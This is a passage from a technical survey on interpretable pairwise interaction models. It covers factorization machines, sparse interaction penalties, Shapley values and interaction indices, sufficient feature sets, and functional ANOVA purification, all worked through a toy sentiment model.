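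With enough coordinates, a factorization machine can represent any set of pair weights. Each added coordinate lets the model fit more exceptions, but estimating them takes more data. Rendle therefore recommends a small k when data are sparse, which means accepting some errors of this kind to get better estimates overall.

### Why single coordinates have no meaning

In the example, it is tempting to read the first coordinate as sentiment, since it is high for "good" and "great" and negative for "not". But the same pair weights can come from very different coordinates. Replace every vector (a, b) with (0.6a + 0.8b, −0.8a + 0.6b), which rotates all of them by the same angle:

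| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| not | (−1.5, 1.0) | (−0.10, 1.80) |
| good | (2.0, 0.6) | (1.68, −1.24) |
| great | (1.9, 0.5) | (1.54, −1.22) |
| film | (0.4, 0.9) | (0.96, 0.22) |

The first coordinate of "not" is now almost zero, but the weight of (not, good) is still −0.10 × 1.68 − 1.80 × 1.24 = −2.40. Rotation preserves the weight of every pair, for any number of coordinates, because a rotation R satisfies RᵀR = I, so ⟨Rv_i, Rv_j⟩ = v_iᵀRᵀRv_j = ⟨v_i, v_j⟩.

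Since the rotated model makes identical predictions, no amount of data can favour one version. The usual squared penalty doesn't favour one either, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. Two training runs could arrive at the same pair weights with completely different coordinates. An auditor can therefore interpret inner products, as well as the lengths of vectors and the angles between them, but not the individual numbers. (Penalties on the absolute size of coordinates do depend on the rotation, so they single out certain axes, though not necessarily meaningful ones.)

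### Making the pair matrix sparse

To get a readable list of pairs, several researchers have added penalties that set parts of the vectors to zero. Atarashi, Oyama and Kurihara (2021) show in *Factorization Machines with Regularization for Sparse Feature Interactions* that the earlier penalties select individual features rather than pairs.

One of these penalties acts on the length of each vector and sets whole vectors to zero. A feature with a zero vector loses all its pairs, while the remaining features normally keep every pair among themselves. Removing (not, film) would therefore mean removing either all the pairs of "not" or all the pairs of "film". The list of pairs also grows or shrinks in jumps, since 45 features form 990 pairs and 46 form 1,035.

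Another penalty, the L1 penalty on single coordinates, puts zeros into the vectors, but a pair's weight is exactly zero only if no coordinate is non-zero in both vectors (or if the products happen to cancel, which is very unlikely with fitted numbers). If k = 30 and a random half of the coordinates are zero, 99.98% of pairs still share at least one non-zero coordinate. Atarashi and colleagues applied the penalty to random vectors for 200 features and found that it tended to leave either all the pairs or none. They drew the coordinates from a standard normal distribution, for which a penalty of 1 should leave, on average, about 96% of the pairs, a penalty of 2 should leave 6%, and a penalty of 4 practically none.

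What one would like to penalise is the total size of the pair weights, Σ|⟨v_i, v_j⟩|, as the lasso does for separately stored weights. But then every training step would have to go through all the pairs. Atarashi and colleagues instead penalise a quantity that is at least as large, by the triangle inequality:

|⟨v_i, v_j⟩| ≤ Σ_f |v_if| |v_jf|

For (not, film), the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. The sum of the right side over all pairs has the same form as the sum in the score, so the same shortcut computes it in linear time:

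½ Σ_f [ (Σ_i |v_if|)² − Σ_i v_if² ]

This penalty penalises a non-zero number in position f more heavily the more other features use that position. The fit therefore tends to divide the features into groups that use different positions, and features with no position in common have a pair weight of exactly zero. For example, *not* = (−1.2, 0), *good* = (2.0, 0.6) and *film* = (0, 0.9) give pair weights of −2.4 for (not, good), 0.54 for (good, film) and 0 for the unwanted pair (not, film). Each word still belongs to at least one pair with a non-zero weight.

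Atarashi and colleagues also prove that if k is large enough, and the vectors have no other penalty, the best solution makes the same predictions as a model with separate pair weights and a lasso penalty. So the model shares information between pairs only if k is kept small. With a k that large, examples of "not good" don't help it estimate the weight for "not great".

In a test on artificial data, 80 of 100 features formed eight groups of ten, and two features interacted only if they were in the same group. With 200 examples, the new penalty recovered exactly the 360 interacting pairs, out of 4,950 possible pairs, in about 80% of the runs. The seven other methods never did. The test suited the method, since such groups are easy to represent with few coordinates. Atarashi and colleagues also tuned the penalties on separate datasets whose true pairs they knew, which nobody can do with real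 data.

On real data, they adjusted the penalty until about 1,000 pairs were left:

| Data | Ordinary factorization machine | New penalty, about 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Film ratings (root mean squared error, lower is better) | 0.917 with 3,483,480 pairs | 0.930 |
| Incomes (AUC, higher is better) | 0.9028 with 7,503 pairs | 0.9030 |
| Flight delays (AUC) | 0.7133 with 206,403 pairs | 0.7137 |
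| News texts (AUC) | 0.9920 with no pairs | no suitable penalty found |

For incomes and flight delays, 1,000 pairs did as well as all of them. For news texts, a short list of word pairs looks harder to get. When the number of pairs was not fixed, the new penalty kept 663,794 of them and raised the AUC only to 0.9926, slightly above the AUC from single words alone.

A more recent method, *LIT-LVM* (Nemati, Huang and Xu, 2025), keeps a separate weight w_ij for each pair and uses the vectors only as a guide. It fits the weights with the usual penalties and adds another, λ(w_ij − ⟨v_i, v_j⟩)², for departing from the inner product. If a pair never occurs, only the penalties determine its weight. With the vectors held fixed, an L1 penalty of 1 and λ = 1, each such weight ends up 0.5 closer to zero than its inner product, stopping at zero. (Not, great) then gets −1.85, and the baseless weight of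 (not, film) becomes exactly zero. This removes weak inferences, but a baseless one would survive if its inner product happened to be large.

Nemati and colleagues compared five methods on 22 public datasets, and theirs had the best accuracy on 20 of them. Sparse factorization machines did better than separate weights on 6 of the 10 classification problems but on none of the 12 regression problems. They attribute this weakness to the assumption that inner products fit the pair weights exactly. Their simulations support this explanation, because factorization machines did worse when the true weights deviated from that pattern. Their more flexible method has to store and update every pair weight, so it loses the speed of factorization.

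### Word pairs in reviews

*Contextual and Position-Aware Factorization Machines for Sentiment Classification* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) applies factorization machines to word pairs. Its example is the word "hard", which is a complaint in "this button is hard to push" but praise in a description of a hard phone case. A model with a separate weight for each pair learns the weights for (hard, push) and (hard, case) independently. In a factorization machine, both weights use the same vector for "hard", so each example of one pair also affects the other pair's weight.

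Wang and colleagues trained their models on full reviews of films, phones and restaurants, 2,000 of each, and tested them on 1,000 short snippets per domain. They also tried two variants. One counts only pairs of words at most five positions apart, and the other also gives each word a different vector for each distance. The accuracy on snippets was:

| Model | Films | Phones | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
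| Single words only (logistic regression) | 71.1% | 82.3% | 81.2% |
| Separate pair weights (support vector machine) | 50.0% | 74.0% | 59.4% |
| Factorization machine | 60.7% | 74.5% | 69.8% |
| Nearby pairs only | 78.5% | 82.2% | 83.8% |
| Nearby pairs, vectors depend on distance | 78.9% | 83.3% | 84.2% |

The ordinary factorization machine beat separate pair weights on snippets, but it did worse than a model without pairs on both snippets and full reviews. One likely reason is that the number of pairs varies so much with text length. The average film review in the data had 668 words, which form over 220,000 pairs, while the average snippet had 15 words, which form 105. Weights that add up to a sensible score over 220,000 pairs may not do so over 105. Counting only nearby pairs makes their number grow in proportion to text length and leaves out pairs of unrelated words. The experiment therefore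 supports restricting pairs to neighbouring words more clearly than it supports sharing. It measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether (hard, push) received a negative weight.

### Weights from a language model

A factorization machine has to learn its vectors from the labelled examples, so it has little data for a rare word. *Emb-GAM* (Singh and Gao, 2022) instead takes its vectors from BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Its features are sequences of adjacent words, such as "not good". BERT converts each sequence into an embedding, a vector that represents its content. Emb-GAM adds up the embeddings of all the sequences in a text and fits a single weight vector u to the sum. The coefficient of a sequence is then the inner product of u and its embedding, and the score is the sum of these coefficients.

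Since BERT can embed any sequence, every sequence has a coefficient, even one that did not occur in training. This matters because most longer sequences are rare. In one set of film reviews, 93% of three-word sequences occurred only once. Singh and Gao trained a model on two-word sequences and used it to compute coefficients for three-word phrases, such as "not very amusing". The results correlated strongly with people's ratings of the same phrases.

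These coefficients are not quite pair weights, because they depend on word order and tend to reflect the sentiment of the whole phrase. "Very good" can have a large positive coefficient even if "very" doesn't change the effect of "good". Finding an interaction requires comparing the phrase's coefficient with those of its words, as Singh and Gao did for ten two-word phrases.

On the same film reviews, Emb-GAM classified 81.6% correctly, compared with 75.0% for a model that learned a separate coefficient for each sequence and 87.5% for BERT itself. Emb-GAM also did clearly better than separate coefficients on two other datasets, but only half a percentage point better on a set of tweets labelled by emotion. These results depend on fine-tuning, meaning extra training of BERT on the same kind of task. Without it, accuracy on the tweets fell from 89.5% to 67.1%, and Singh and Gao list this need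 for fine-tuning as a limitation. All of their language models were small by today's standards, so embeddings from current models might do better without fine-tuning.

Auditors will find an unseen phrase harder to check in Emb-GAM than in a factorization machine. In a factorization machine, they can trace the weight of (not, great) to reviews that contain "not good", because the vectors come only from those reviews. In Emb-GAM, the coefficient of an unseen phrase also depends on what BERT learned from other text, and the only practical check is to compare each phrase's coefficient with human judgement.

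## Splitting one score into the contributions of its pairs

Once the pair weights of a model are known, explaining a single prediction is mostly a matter of selection. Keep the terms whose features are all present, and write down what each adds to the score. Take the review "Not a good film, just a boring one", which contains all three words of the toy sentiment model:

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
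| constant | 0 |
| "not" | −0.3 |
| "good" | +1.6 |
| "boring" | −1.5 |
| "not" with "good" | −2.4 |
| **Score** | **−2.6** |

A score of −2.6 means a 7% chance that the review is positive. The entries add up exactly to the score, and the largest belongs to the pair.

Most explanation tools give one number per feature instead of such a list. They have to assign the −2.4 to one or more features, and users can easily misread the result.

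### Half a pair for each word

The most popular of these numbers is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to share the payoff of a game among its players. In machine learning, the features are the players and the score is the payoff, and the method usually goes by the name of SHAP. To compute the values for the review, start from a text with none of the three words, add the words one at a time, and record how much each changes the score. Then average over all possible orders. (Starting from an average text instead of an empty one would give other numbers.)

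"Good" adds 1.6 if it arrives before "not" and −0.8 if it arrives after. Each happens in three of the six orders, so its Shapley value is +0.4. This table compares the Shapley values with two simpler measures, the effect of adding a word to the empty text and its effect in the full text (the score with the word minus the score without it):

| Word | Effect alone | Shapley value | Effect in the full text |
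|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.3 | −1.5 | −2.7 |
| "good" | +1.6 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| "boring" | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Sum | −0.2 | −2.6 | −5.0 |

"Good" has a positive Shapley value, but deleting it from this review raises the score by 0.8, from −2.6 to −1.8. This is because deleting the word removes both its own +1.6 and the pair's entire −2.4, while its Shapley value includes only half of the −2.4. The pair also makes the sums differ, because the words' effects alone leave it out and their effects in the full text count it twice.

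So a writer who wanted to raise the score by deleting just one word with a negative effect would wrongly rule out "good" based on its Shapley value. Keeping "good" would be right if the writer had already deleted "not", but a single number for "good" can't represent both cases.

The equal split follows from the conditions that Shapley placed on a fair division. The values must add up to the total payoff, players who always contribute equally must get equal shares, a player who never changes anything gets nothing, and the values for a sum of two games are the sums of the values for each. The last condition makes it possible to divide the model's terms one by one. In the pair term, "boring" changes nothing and gets 0. "Not" and "good" have identical roles, because the term needs both, so they get −1.2 each. The Shapley value of a word that is present is therefore

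φ_i = w_i + ½ Σ_j w_ij

where j runs over the other words in the text. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, use the general form of this rule, in which a term with three features gives a third to each. The equal split is a convention about fairness, and it contains no evidence about which of the two words is more responsible for the pair's effect.

SHAP interaction values separate pairs from main effects, but they still split each pair's contribution equally between its two features. Software usually returns them as a square table, with the main effects on the diagonal and each pair in two cells. Each row adds up to that feature's Shapley value. For the review, the cells (not, good) and (good, not) both contain −1.2, so the pair's contribution is their sum, −2.4.

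Shapley values alone can't reveal the pair. A model with no pairs and the weights −1.5, +0.4 and −1.5 would have the same Shapley values for this review, but in that model deleting "good" would lower the score. Enouen and Liu prove more generally that Shapley values are enough to decide every hypothesis about a class of models only if the class contains no interactions. They prove a matching result for a related index that also gives values to larger groups of features. With groups of up to two features, the index is enough as long as no interaction involves three or more.

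Enouen and Liu suggest training an additive model on the same data and trusting Shapley values if it matches the original model's accuracy. Passing this check is less informative than failing it, because even some additive functions can be a problem when features are correlated. Enouen and Liu study a version of the Shapley value that accounts for these correlations, and their theorem shows that some additive functions then fall outside the class for which this version always works.

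### The second difference

The contribution of a pair can also be measured from outside, using only the model's scores. The *second difference* of features i and j is

f(both) − f(i only) − f(j only) + f(neither)

with all other features held at the same values in the four scores. In a pairwise model, it makes no difference what those values are. To see this, sort the terms of the model by which of the two features they contain:

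- The constant and the terms without i or j are the same in all four scores. They enter twice with a plus and twice with a minus, so they cancel.
- The main effect of i, and its pairs with features other than j, appear in f(both) with a plus and in f(i only) with a minus. They cancel too, and so do the corresponding terms for j.
- The pair term of i and j appears only in f(both), so the second difference equals w_ij.

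For "not" and "good" in a text without "boring", this is the difference of −2.4 found earlier. With "boring" in the text, it is −2.6 + 1.8 − 0.1 − 1.5, which is again −2.4. The argument also works for numerical features with pair terms of any shape, if "absent" means that a feature has a chosen baseline value. The result then depends on the baseline, but still not on the other features.

If the second difference does change with the other features, the model must contain a term with three or more features. It is then unclear which of the many possible second differences to report, and researchers have proposed several averages. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, compare two of them. Write Δ(T) for the second difference when the other features present are those in a set T with t members, out of n features altogether. The older *Shapley interaction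 index* is

Σ_T [ t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] Δ(T)

and their own *Shapley-Taylor index* is

Σ_T [ 2 / (n × C(n − 1, t)) ] Δ(T)

where C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t things from n − 1. Both come from random orders. For the Shapley interaction index, glue i and j together, shuffle them with the other features, and let T be whatever comes before the glued pair. For the Shapley-Taylor index, shuffle all the features separately and let T be whatever comes before both i and j. In each case the weights are probabilities that add up to 1. In a pairwise model, every Δ(T) equals w_ij, so both averages equal w_ij as well.

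A single third-order term is enough to make the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index differ. Suppose the toy model also adds 1.2 when all three words are present, which raises the score of the review to −1.4. The second difference of "not" and "good" is still −2.4 without "boring", but −1.2 with it. The Shapley interaction index weights the two values equally. The Shapley-Taylor index gives the value with "boring" a third of the weight, because "boring" comes first in a third of all orders.

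| Term | In the model | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor index |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| "good" | +1.6 | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| "boring" | −1.5 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| "not" with "good" | −2.4 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| "not" with "boring" | 0 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| "good" with "boring" | 0 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| All three | +1.2 | | |
| Sum | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

The Shapley-Taylor index leaves the main effects alone and divides the 1.2 equally among the three pairs. The Shapley interaction index adds 0.6 to every pair, 1.8 in all. It has no main effects of its own, so the table uses a definition from Dhamdhere and colleagues, who subtract half of each pair's value from the Shapley value. This lowers each main effect by 0.2 and makes the sum come out right. (In a similar example, they print a correction to the main effects that is twice as large, but with it the terms no longer add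 up to the score.)

Neither index recovers the true pair weight, and both assign values to pairs whose weight is zero. An index can also be zero when there are many interactions. In a majority vote among three features, the second difference of any two features is +1 when the third is absent and −1 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0, while the Shapley-Taylor index is 1/3.

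Dhamdhere and colleagues applied their index to a neural network trained on film reviews. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction for the negation was worth 78% of the total change in score. One would hope to find such a pair, but the 78% may include shares of interactions among larger groups of words, because the network doesn't limit the size of its interactions. The time needed to compute the exact index grows exponentially with the number of words, so the team computed it only among a few words that another method had already marked as influential.

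### Exact Shapley values from two orders

A Shapley value is an average over every possible order of the features, and nine features have 362,880 orders. In a pairwise model, averaging over any one order and its reverse gives the same value. The SHAP software's documentation had included this claim for years, but Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) found no proof of it, so they gave one in *Shapley Values*.

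The reason is simple. When the words arrive one at a time, the model adds a pair term at the moment the second of its two words arrives, so that word gets the whole amount. In the reverse order, the other word arrives second and gets it. The average of the two orders is half each:

| Word | Order: not, good, boring | Order: boring, good, not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.3 | −2.7 | −1.5 |
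| "good" | −0.8 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| "boring" | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

With a third-order term, the result depends on which orders one picks. The extra 1.2 for all three words goes to "boring" in one of these orders and to "not" in the other, so averaging gives those two words 0.6 each and "good" nothing, instead of 0.4 for every word. Another such pair of orders would divide the 1.2 differently. If two of these pairs of orders give different results, the model isn't purely pairwise, but matching results from a few of them don't prove that it is.

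Mayer and Wüthrich also show that the trick still works for part of a model. If some features interact only in pairs, and only among themselves, their values are exact however the remaining features interact. In an example with five features, one order and its reverse gave exact values for the two features that met this condition. The other three interacted in a more complicated way, and their values were far off (for example, 1.48 instead of 0.60).

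KernelSHAP, a common method for approximating Shapley values, can also give exact values for a pairwise model. It computes the model's score for random subsets of features and fits an additive model to the results. If each subset is paired with its complement (the features it leaves out), a small number of subsets is enough for the values to be exact. *PolySHAP* (2026) derives this from a more general theorem that, with paired subsets, the additive fit gives the same Shapley values as a fit that includes a term for every pair.

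These shortcuts are useful when the pair terms are the outputs of a neural network. They aren't needed when the model has only words and pair weights, because the formula with half of each pair weight is faster. Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich (2025), in *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks*, built such a network for insurance pricing. It converts each feature into a short vector, then feeds every pair of vectors through one small shared network, along with a few learned numbers specific to that pair. The result is a number between 0 and 1, which the model multiplies by a learned weight. The score is the sum of these products over all pairs, including each feature paired with itself, which serves as that feature's main effect.

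Richman and colleagues trained it on 610,206 French car insurance policies to predict how often drivers make claims. On 67,801 other policies, the prediction loss (lower is better) was:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| No features | 25.445 |
| Additive model | 23.956 |
| Ordinary neural network | 23.783 |
| Best earlier transformer | 23.711 |
| Pairwise network | 23.667 |

Each neural network in the table is an average of several training runs. The pairwise network's improvement over the additive model was about a fifth of the additive model's improvement over using no features. The networks with unrestricted interactions did slightly worse than the pairwise network, so we see no sign that leaving out groups of three or more features reduced accuracy, though this is only one dataset with nine features.

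For the Shapley values, Richman and colleagues started from the average of 2,000 real policies instead of from absent features. Each prediction took 20 rounds of evaluation, one for every step of the two orders, and a laptop explained 100 predictions in 23 seconds. They compare the 20 rounds with the 362,880 orders that a network with larger interactions would require. This overstates the advantage, because those orders pass through only 512 different subsets of the nine features. The difference is much larger for 200 words, which would take 402 rounds instead of 2²⁰⁰.

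The network keeps all 36 pairs, so a complete list for one driver has 45 entries. The design also doesn't prevent a pair's output from containing part of a main effect, so the network's entries are harder to interpret than the toy model's weights.

### Six ways a feature can act

Even a reader with a complete list has to combine several entries to see what a word does in a text. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, proposes a label for each feature that sums this up. The labels compare the effect of a feature alone with its effect in context, which are the outer columns of the earlier table:

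| Label | Rule | In the review |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | No relevant effect alone or in context | |
| Standalone | About the same effect in both | "boring" (−1.5 and −1.5) |
| Reversed | Opposite signs | "good" (+1.6 and −0.8) |
| Amplified | Stronger in context | "not" (−0.3 and −2.7) |
| Redundant | Weaker in context, but the other features make up at least half of the loss | |
| Gated | Weaker in context, and the other features don't make up for it | |

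In a pairwise model with absence as the baseline, these effects can be read directly from the list. The effect of feature i alone is w_i, and its effect in context is w_i plus the weights of all its pairs with other features present. For models in general, Oh estimates both effects by swapping feature values with those of randomly chosen examples and averaging the results.

Interaction values can't distinguish a redundant feature from a gated one. If an alarm sounds when either of two sensors is on, and both are on, the first sensor is redundant because the second would have set off the alarm anyway. If a second alarm requires both sensors, and only the first is on, the first sensor is gated because it can do nothing until the other is on. When each sensor is normally on half the time, the Shapley interaction value is −0.25 in both cases: 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 for the first alarm and 0 − 0.5 −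 0 + 0.25 for the second alarm.

Oh tested the labels on three kinds of models trained on artificial data in which the role of each feature was known. The labels were right in 86–88% of cases. A rule based on the sign and size of interaction values was right in about 50%, and it never separated redundant from gated features. Most of the improvement came from the labelling rules rather than from Oh's way of estimating the effects. The same rules were about as accurate when applied to Shapley values, including those of all the other features.

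On four real datasets, Oh took pairs of entries with nearly equal SHAP values and found that 45–57% of them had different labels. In a model of medical charges, for example, smoking by itself raised the predicted charge a great deal, but the context added about $7,200 on average for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more and subtracted about $8,800 for those below 30. These averages come from a small test set, with only seven smokers in the group at 30 or more, and they describe the model, not the causes of medical costs.

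The labels depend on how large an effect has to be to count as relevant. Oh found that labels from trained models matched those from the true functions in 95% of cases at the default threshold, but in only 60–70% at a threshold one tenth as large. Oh did not test whether the labels help people.

A label also combines all of a feature's pairs, so opposite weights can cancel. If a word forms one pair with a weight of +2 and another with a weight of −2, and both partners are in the text, the word has the same effect alone and in context. It would be labeled standalone, although deleting either partner would change its effect by 2. In a sparse pairwise model, the list of pairs is a safer explanation than the label because it shows both weights.

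### The smallest set of features that fixes a prediction

A different kind of explanation looks for the smallest set of features that guarantees the predicted class. A set is *sufficient* if holding its features fixed preserves the class however the other features change within some allowed range.

Suppose any of the three words in the review may be deleted. Keeping "not" is sufficient to guarantee a negative prediction, because the possible scores are then −0.3, −1.1, −1.8 and −2.6. "Boring" has the same Shapley value as "not", −1.5, but keeping it is insufficient because "good" and "boring" without "not" score +0.1.

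Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, study how to find these sets in neural additive models, in which each term is a small neural network. If the model has no interactions, a program that proves bounds on a network's output can find the smallest set in a number of steps proportional to the size of the model. They prove that allowing some fixed number of features per term makes the problem as hard as it is for unrestricted networks, where the number of steps can grow exponentially. They don't show that this holds for two features per term, so models with only pairs might be easier.

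They avoid this difficulty in two ways. One is to require a stronger guarantee, in which the free features can change separately for each term, even if the changes contradict each other. One can then find the most each term could push the score towards the other class, and add up these amounts. The guarantee holds if the total is no larger than the score's distance from zero.

For the review, that distance is 2.6. If "good" is free, the pair term could rise by 2.4 and the main effect of "good" can't rise, so fixing "not" and "boring" is enough. If "boring" is also free, the total is 2.4 + 1.5 = 3.9, which exceeds 2.6. But the calculation treats "good" as present in its main effect and absent from the pair, so it doesn't show that fixing "not" alone is sufficient. A set of words found this way is always sufficient but can be larger than necessary.

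The other way works if the interactions are sparse. It groups all features that are connected through shared terms and treats each group as one term. "Not" and "good" form one group, and "boring" forms another. With "not" fixed, deleting "good" raises the first group's score from −1.1 to −0.3, a change of 0.8. Deleting "boring" adds 1.5, and the total of 2.3 is below 2.6, so the method correctly finds that "not" is sufficient. Because the groups share no features, no contradictions can arise and the answer is always the smallest set.

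Refaeli and colleagues tested both on nine datasets, using models with terms for single features and pairs. They compared their methods with two greedy searches, which start from all the features and drop one at a time as long as the guarantee still holds. Set sizes are percentages of all features, and the table shows the better of the two greedy results in each column:

| Dataset | Pairs in the model | Accuracy | Set size, new | Set size, greedy | Time, new | Time, greedy |
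|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | all | 86% | 25.7% | 45.2% | 63 s | 2,200 s |
| | sparse | 86% | 19.5% | 23.7% | 867 s | 1,070 s |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | all | 67% | 50.6% | 39.9% | 26 s | 1,806 s |
| | sparse | 68% | 19.7% | 23.7% | 40 s | 168 s |
| HELOC (home loans) | all | 72% | 38.4% | 72.0% | 910 s | 3,596 s |
| | sparse | 74% | 21.1% | 55.2% | 710 s | 2,991 s |
| California Housing | all | 89% | 19.7% | 16.0% | 72 s | 18 s |
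| | sparse | 88% | 15.7% | 15.8% | 50 s | 10 s |

For the sparse models, the new method found the smallest sets on all nine datasets, as the theory implies, and was fastest on seven. For the models with all pairs, it was fastest on eight datasets but, because of the stronger guarantee, found the smallest sets on only four. Run times varied widely between examples. On Adult with all pairs, the mean was 63 seconds and the standard deviation was 364. The sparse models and those with all pairs differed in accuracy by less than two percentage points.

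These guarantees cover only small changes, since the free features could move at most a distance of 0.1 from the original input. A set that is sufficient for small changes may not be sufficient for larger ones, so these guarantees are much weaker than one that covers deleting whole words.

Text would also strain the sparsity assumption, which limits the size of connected groups rather than the number of pairs. If "not" forms pairs with 100 different words, a person could read the list of pairs in a few minutes, but all 101 words belong to a single group. The method of Refaeli and colleagues has to examine every combination of fixed and free features within a group, which here means 2¹⁰¹ combinations.

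## Separating a pair's effect from the effects of its two features

The contributions in the last section came directly from the toy sentiment model's weights, but the same model can be written with different weights. We can move part of a pair term into the main effects, or the other way round, without changing any prediction. Two people describing the same model can therefore disagree about whether "good" raises the score.

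### The same function with different pair terms

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, start with two functions of two 0/1 features. AND is 1 only when both features are present, and OR is 1 when at least one is. They look like opposite kinds of interaction, since in AND the features need each other and in OR either can replace the other. But both consist of the same main effects and a multiple of XOR, the exclusive-or:

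AND = ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½ XOR

OR = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½ XOR

If both features are present, XOR is 0 and both formulas give 1. If only one is present, XOR is 1, so the first formula gives 0 and the second gives 1. When the four combinations are equally common, removing the constant and the main effects leaves the following:

| Features present | AND | OR | Interaction in AND | Interaction in OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
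| neither | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| only one | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| both | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

Lengerich and colleagues call the two interactions identical, but by their own formulas they have the same size and opposite signs.

Since AND = x₁ + x₂ − OR, you can replace an AND term with an OR term and adjust the main effects to match. For example, the toy model could have weights of −2.7 for "not" and −0.8 for "good", and add 2.4 when at least one of the words is present. All four scores would stay the same, but "good" would have a negative main effect.

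GA²Ms allow this freedom because they store each pair as a whole table or surface. A model that multiplies features has only one set of weights for a given coding, provided that all four combinations occur in the data. But the meaning of those weights still depends on where each feature has its zero. For any numbers α and β, Lengerich and colleagues note,

a + b x₁ + c x₂ + d x₁x₂ = (a − dαβ) + (b + dβ) x₁ + (c + dα) x₂ + d (x₁ − α)(x₂ − β)

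Setting α = 2/3 for "not" and β = −1/8 for "good" makes both main effects of the toy model zero, and the score becomes −0.2 − 2.4 (x_not − 2/3)(x_good + 1/8). A reader who saw only this form would conclude that neither word affects the score except in combination with the other.

### Measuring from the average text

One natural choice for α and β is the average value of each feature. Suppose that "not" occurs in 40% of texts and "good" in 30%, independently. The formula then gives

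score = 0.288 − 1.02 x_not + 0.64 x_good − 2.4 (x_not − 0.4)(x_good − 0.3)

The effect of "good" falls from 1.6 to 0.64, and that of "not" goes from −0.3 to −1.02. The pair weight is still −2.4, but the pair now contributes to every text:

| Words present | Share of texts | Pair, 0/1 coding | Pair, centred coding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 42% | 0 | −0.288 | 0 |
| only "not" | 28% | 0 | +0.432 | −0.3 |
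| only "good" | 18% | 0 | +0.672 | +1.6 |
| both | 12% | −2.4 | −1.008 | −1.1 |

In 0/1 coding, the main effect of "good" is the amount the word adds to the score of a text without "not". In centred coding, it is the average amount the word adds over all texts. "Good" raises the score by 1.6 in the 60% of texts without "not" and lowers it by 0.8 in the other 40%, so its main effect is 1.6 in 0/1 coding and 0.64 in centred coding.

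The pair term then corrects the average effects for each text. It contributes +0.672 to a text with only "good" because the average of 0.64 includes a penalty for texts with "not", which doesn't apply to this text. This is an odd explanation for a single review's high score, since it credits a pair of words when only one is present. 0/1 coding is usually clearer for explaining a single review, while centred coding is better for describing how the model treats a whole collection, because its main effects are averages over the texts that actually occur. Setting the pair term to zero produces a different model under each coding.

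The choice of coding also affects how important the pair looks. The score's variance across these texts is 0.626. The pair term's variance is almost as large in 0/1 coding, at 0.608, but only 0.290 in centred coding, or 46% of the score's variance. Most of the difference is variation that the main effects can express on their own.

Shapley values also change if the baseline is an average text instead of an empty one. In a text with both words, the Shapley value of "good" is then its centred main effect, 0.64 × 0.7 = 0.448, plus half of the pair's −1.008, for a total of −0.056. It was +0.4 with the empty text as the baseline.

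### The functional ANOVA

Centring each feature separates the pair's effect from the features' own effects only when the features are independent. If "not" and "good" keep the same frequencies but occur together in 20% of texts instead of 12%, the centred pair term averages −0.45 among texts with "good" and −0.08 among texts without it. So the pair term still includes an effect of "good" alone.

The *functional ANOVA* is a decomposition that rules this out. Wassily Hoeffding introduced it in 1948 for independent features, and Charles Stone and Giles Hooker later extended it to dependent ones. It requires a weight w(x_i, x_j) for every combination of values, such as the share of texts in which the combination occurs. A pair term must then satisfy two conditions:

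Σ over x_j of w(x_i, x_j) f_ij(x_i, x_j) = 0, for every value of x_i

Σ over x_i of w(x_i, x_j) f_ij(x_i, x_j) = 0, for every value of x_j

Every row and column of the pair's table must have a weighted average of zero, and so must each main effect. Lengerich and colleagues call a pair term that meets this condition a *pure* interaction, because knowing the value of one feature doesn't change the term's average. If all combinations of feature values have positive weight, exactly one set of terms meets these conditions and reproduces the model.

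With two features, this means finding the additive model closest to the scores in weighted squared error and calling the remainder the interaction. With more features, a pure pair term is still uncorrelated with any function of either of its own features, but it can correlate with a third feature. Two main effects can also correlate with each other, so the variances of the terms need not add up to the variance of the score.

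*Purification* converts an existing model into this form. Lengerich and colleagues do it by moving averages out of the pair tables:

1. In each row of a pair's table, compute the weighted average, subtract it from every cell of the row, and add it to the main effect at that row's value.
2. Do the same for each column.
3. Repeat both steps until all the averages are zero, or close enough.
4. When all the pairs are done, subtract the weighted average of each main effect and add it to the constant.

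The algorithm adds to one term whatever it subtracts from another, so the model's predictions don't change. If the model also has terms for groups of three or more features, the algorithm starts with the largest groups and then moves to smaller ones.

In the toy model with independent words, let the rows of the table show whether "good" is present and the columns whether "not" is. The table starts with −2.4 where both words are present and 0 elsewhere. Among texts with "good", 40% contain "not", so that row averages −0.96. Moving this average into the effect of "good" lowers the effect from 1.6 to 0.64 and leaves −1.44 for both words and +0.96 for "good" alone. The column with "not" now averages 0.3 × (−1.44) = −0.432, and the column without "not" averages 0.3 × 0.96 = +0.288. Moving these averages out of the table changes the effect of "not" by −0.72, to −1.02. The table now has −1.008 for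 both words, +0.672 for "good" alone, +0.432 for "not" alone and −0.288 for neither. These are the same values as in centred coding, and every row and column averages zero. Step 4 brings the constant to 0.072, the average score.

One pass was enough here because the words are independent. Lengerich and colleagues prove that one pass is enough if the weights are equal along the rows or along the columns. For other weights, they state that each pass at least halves the amount left to move, so reducing it to 1% would take at most seven passes. In their experiments with random tables, almost everything moved in the first pass.

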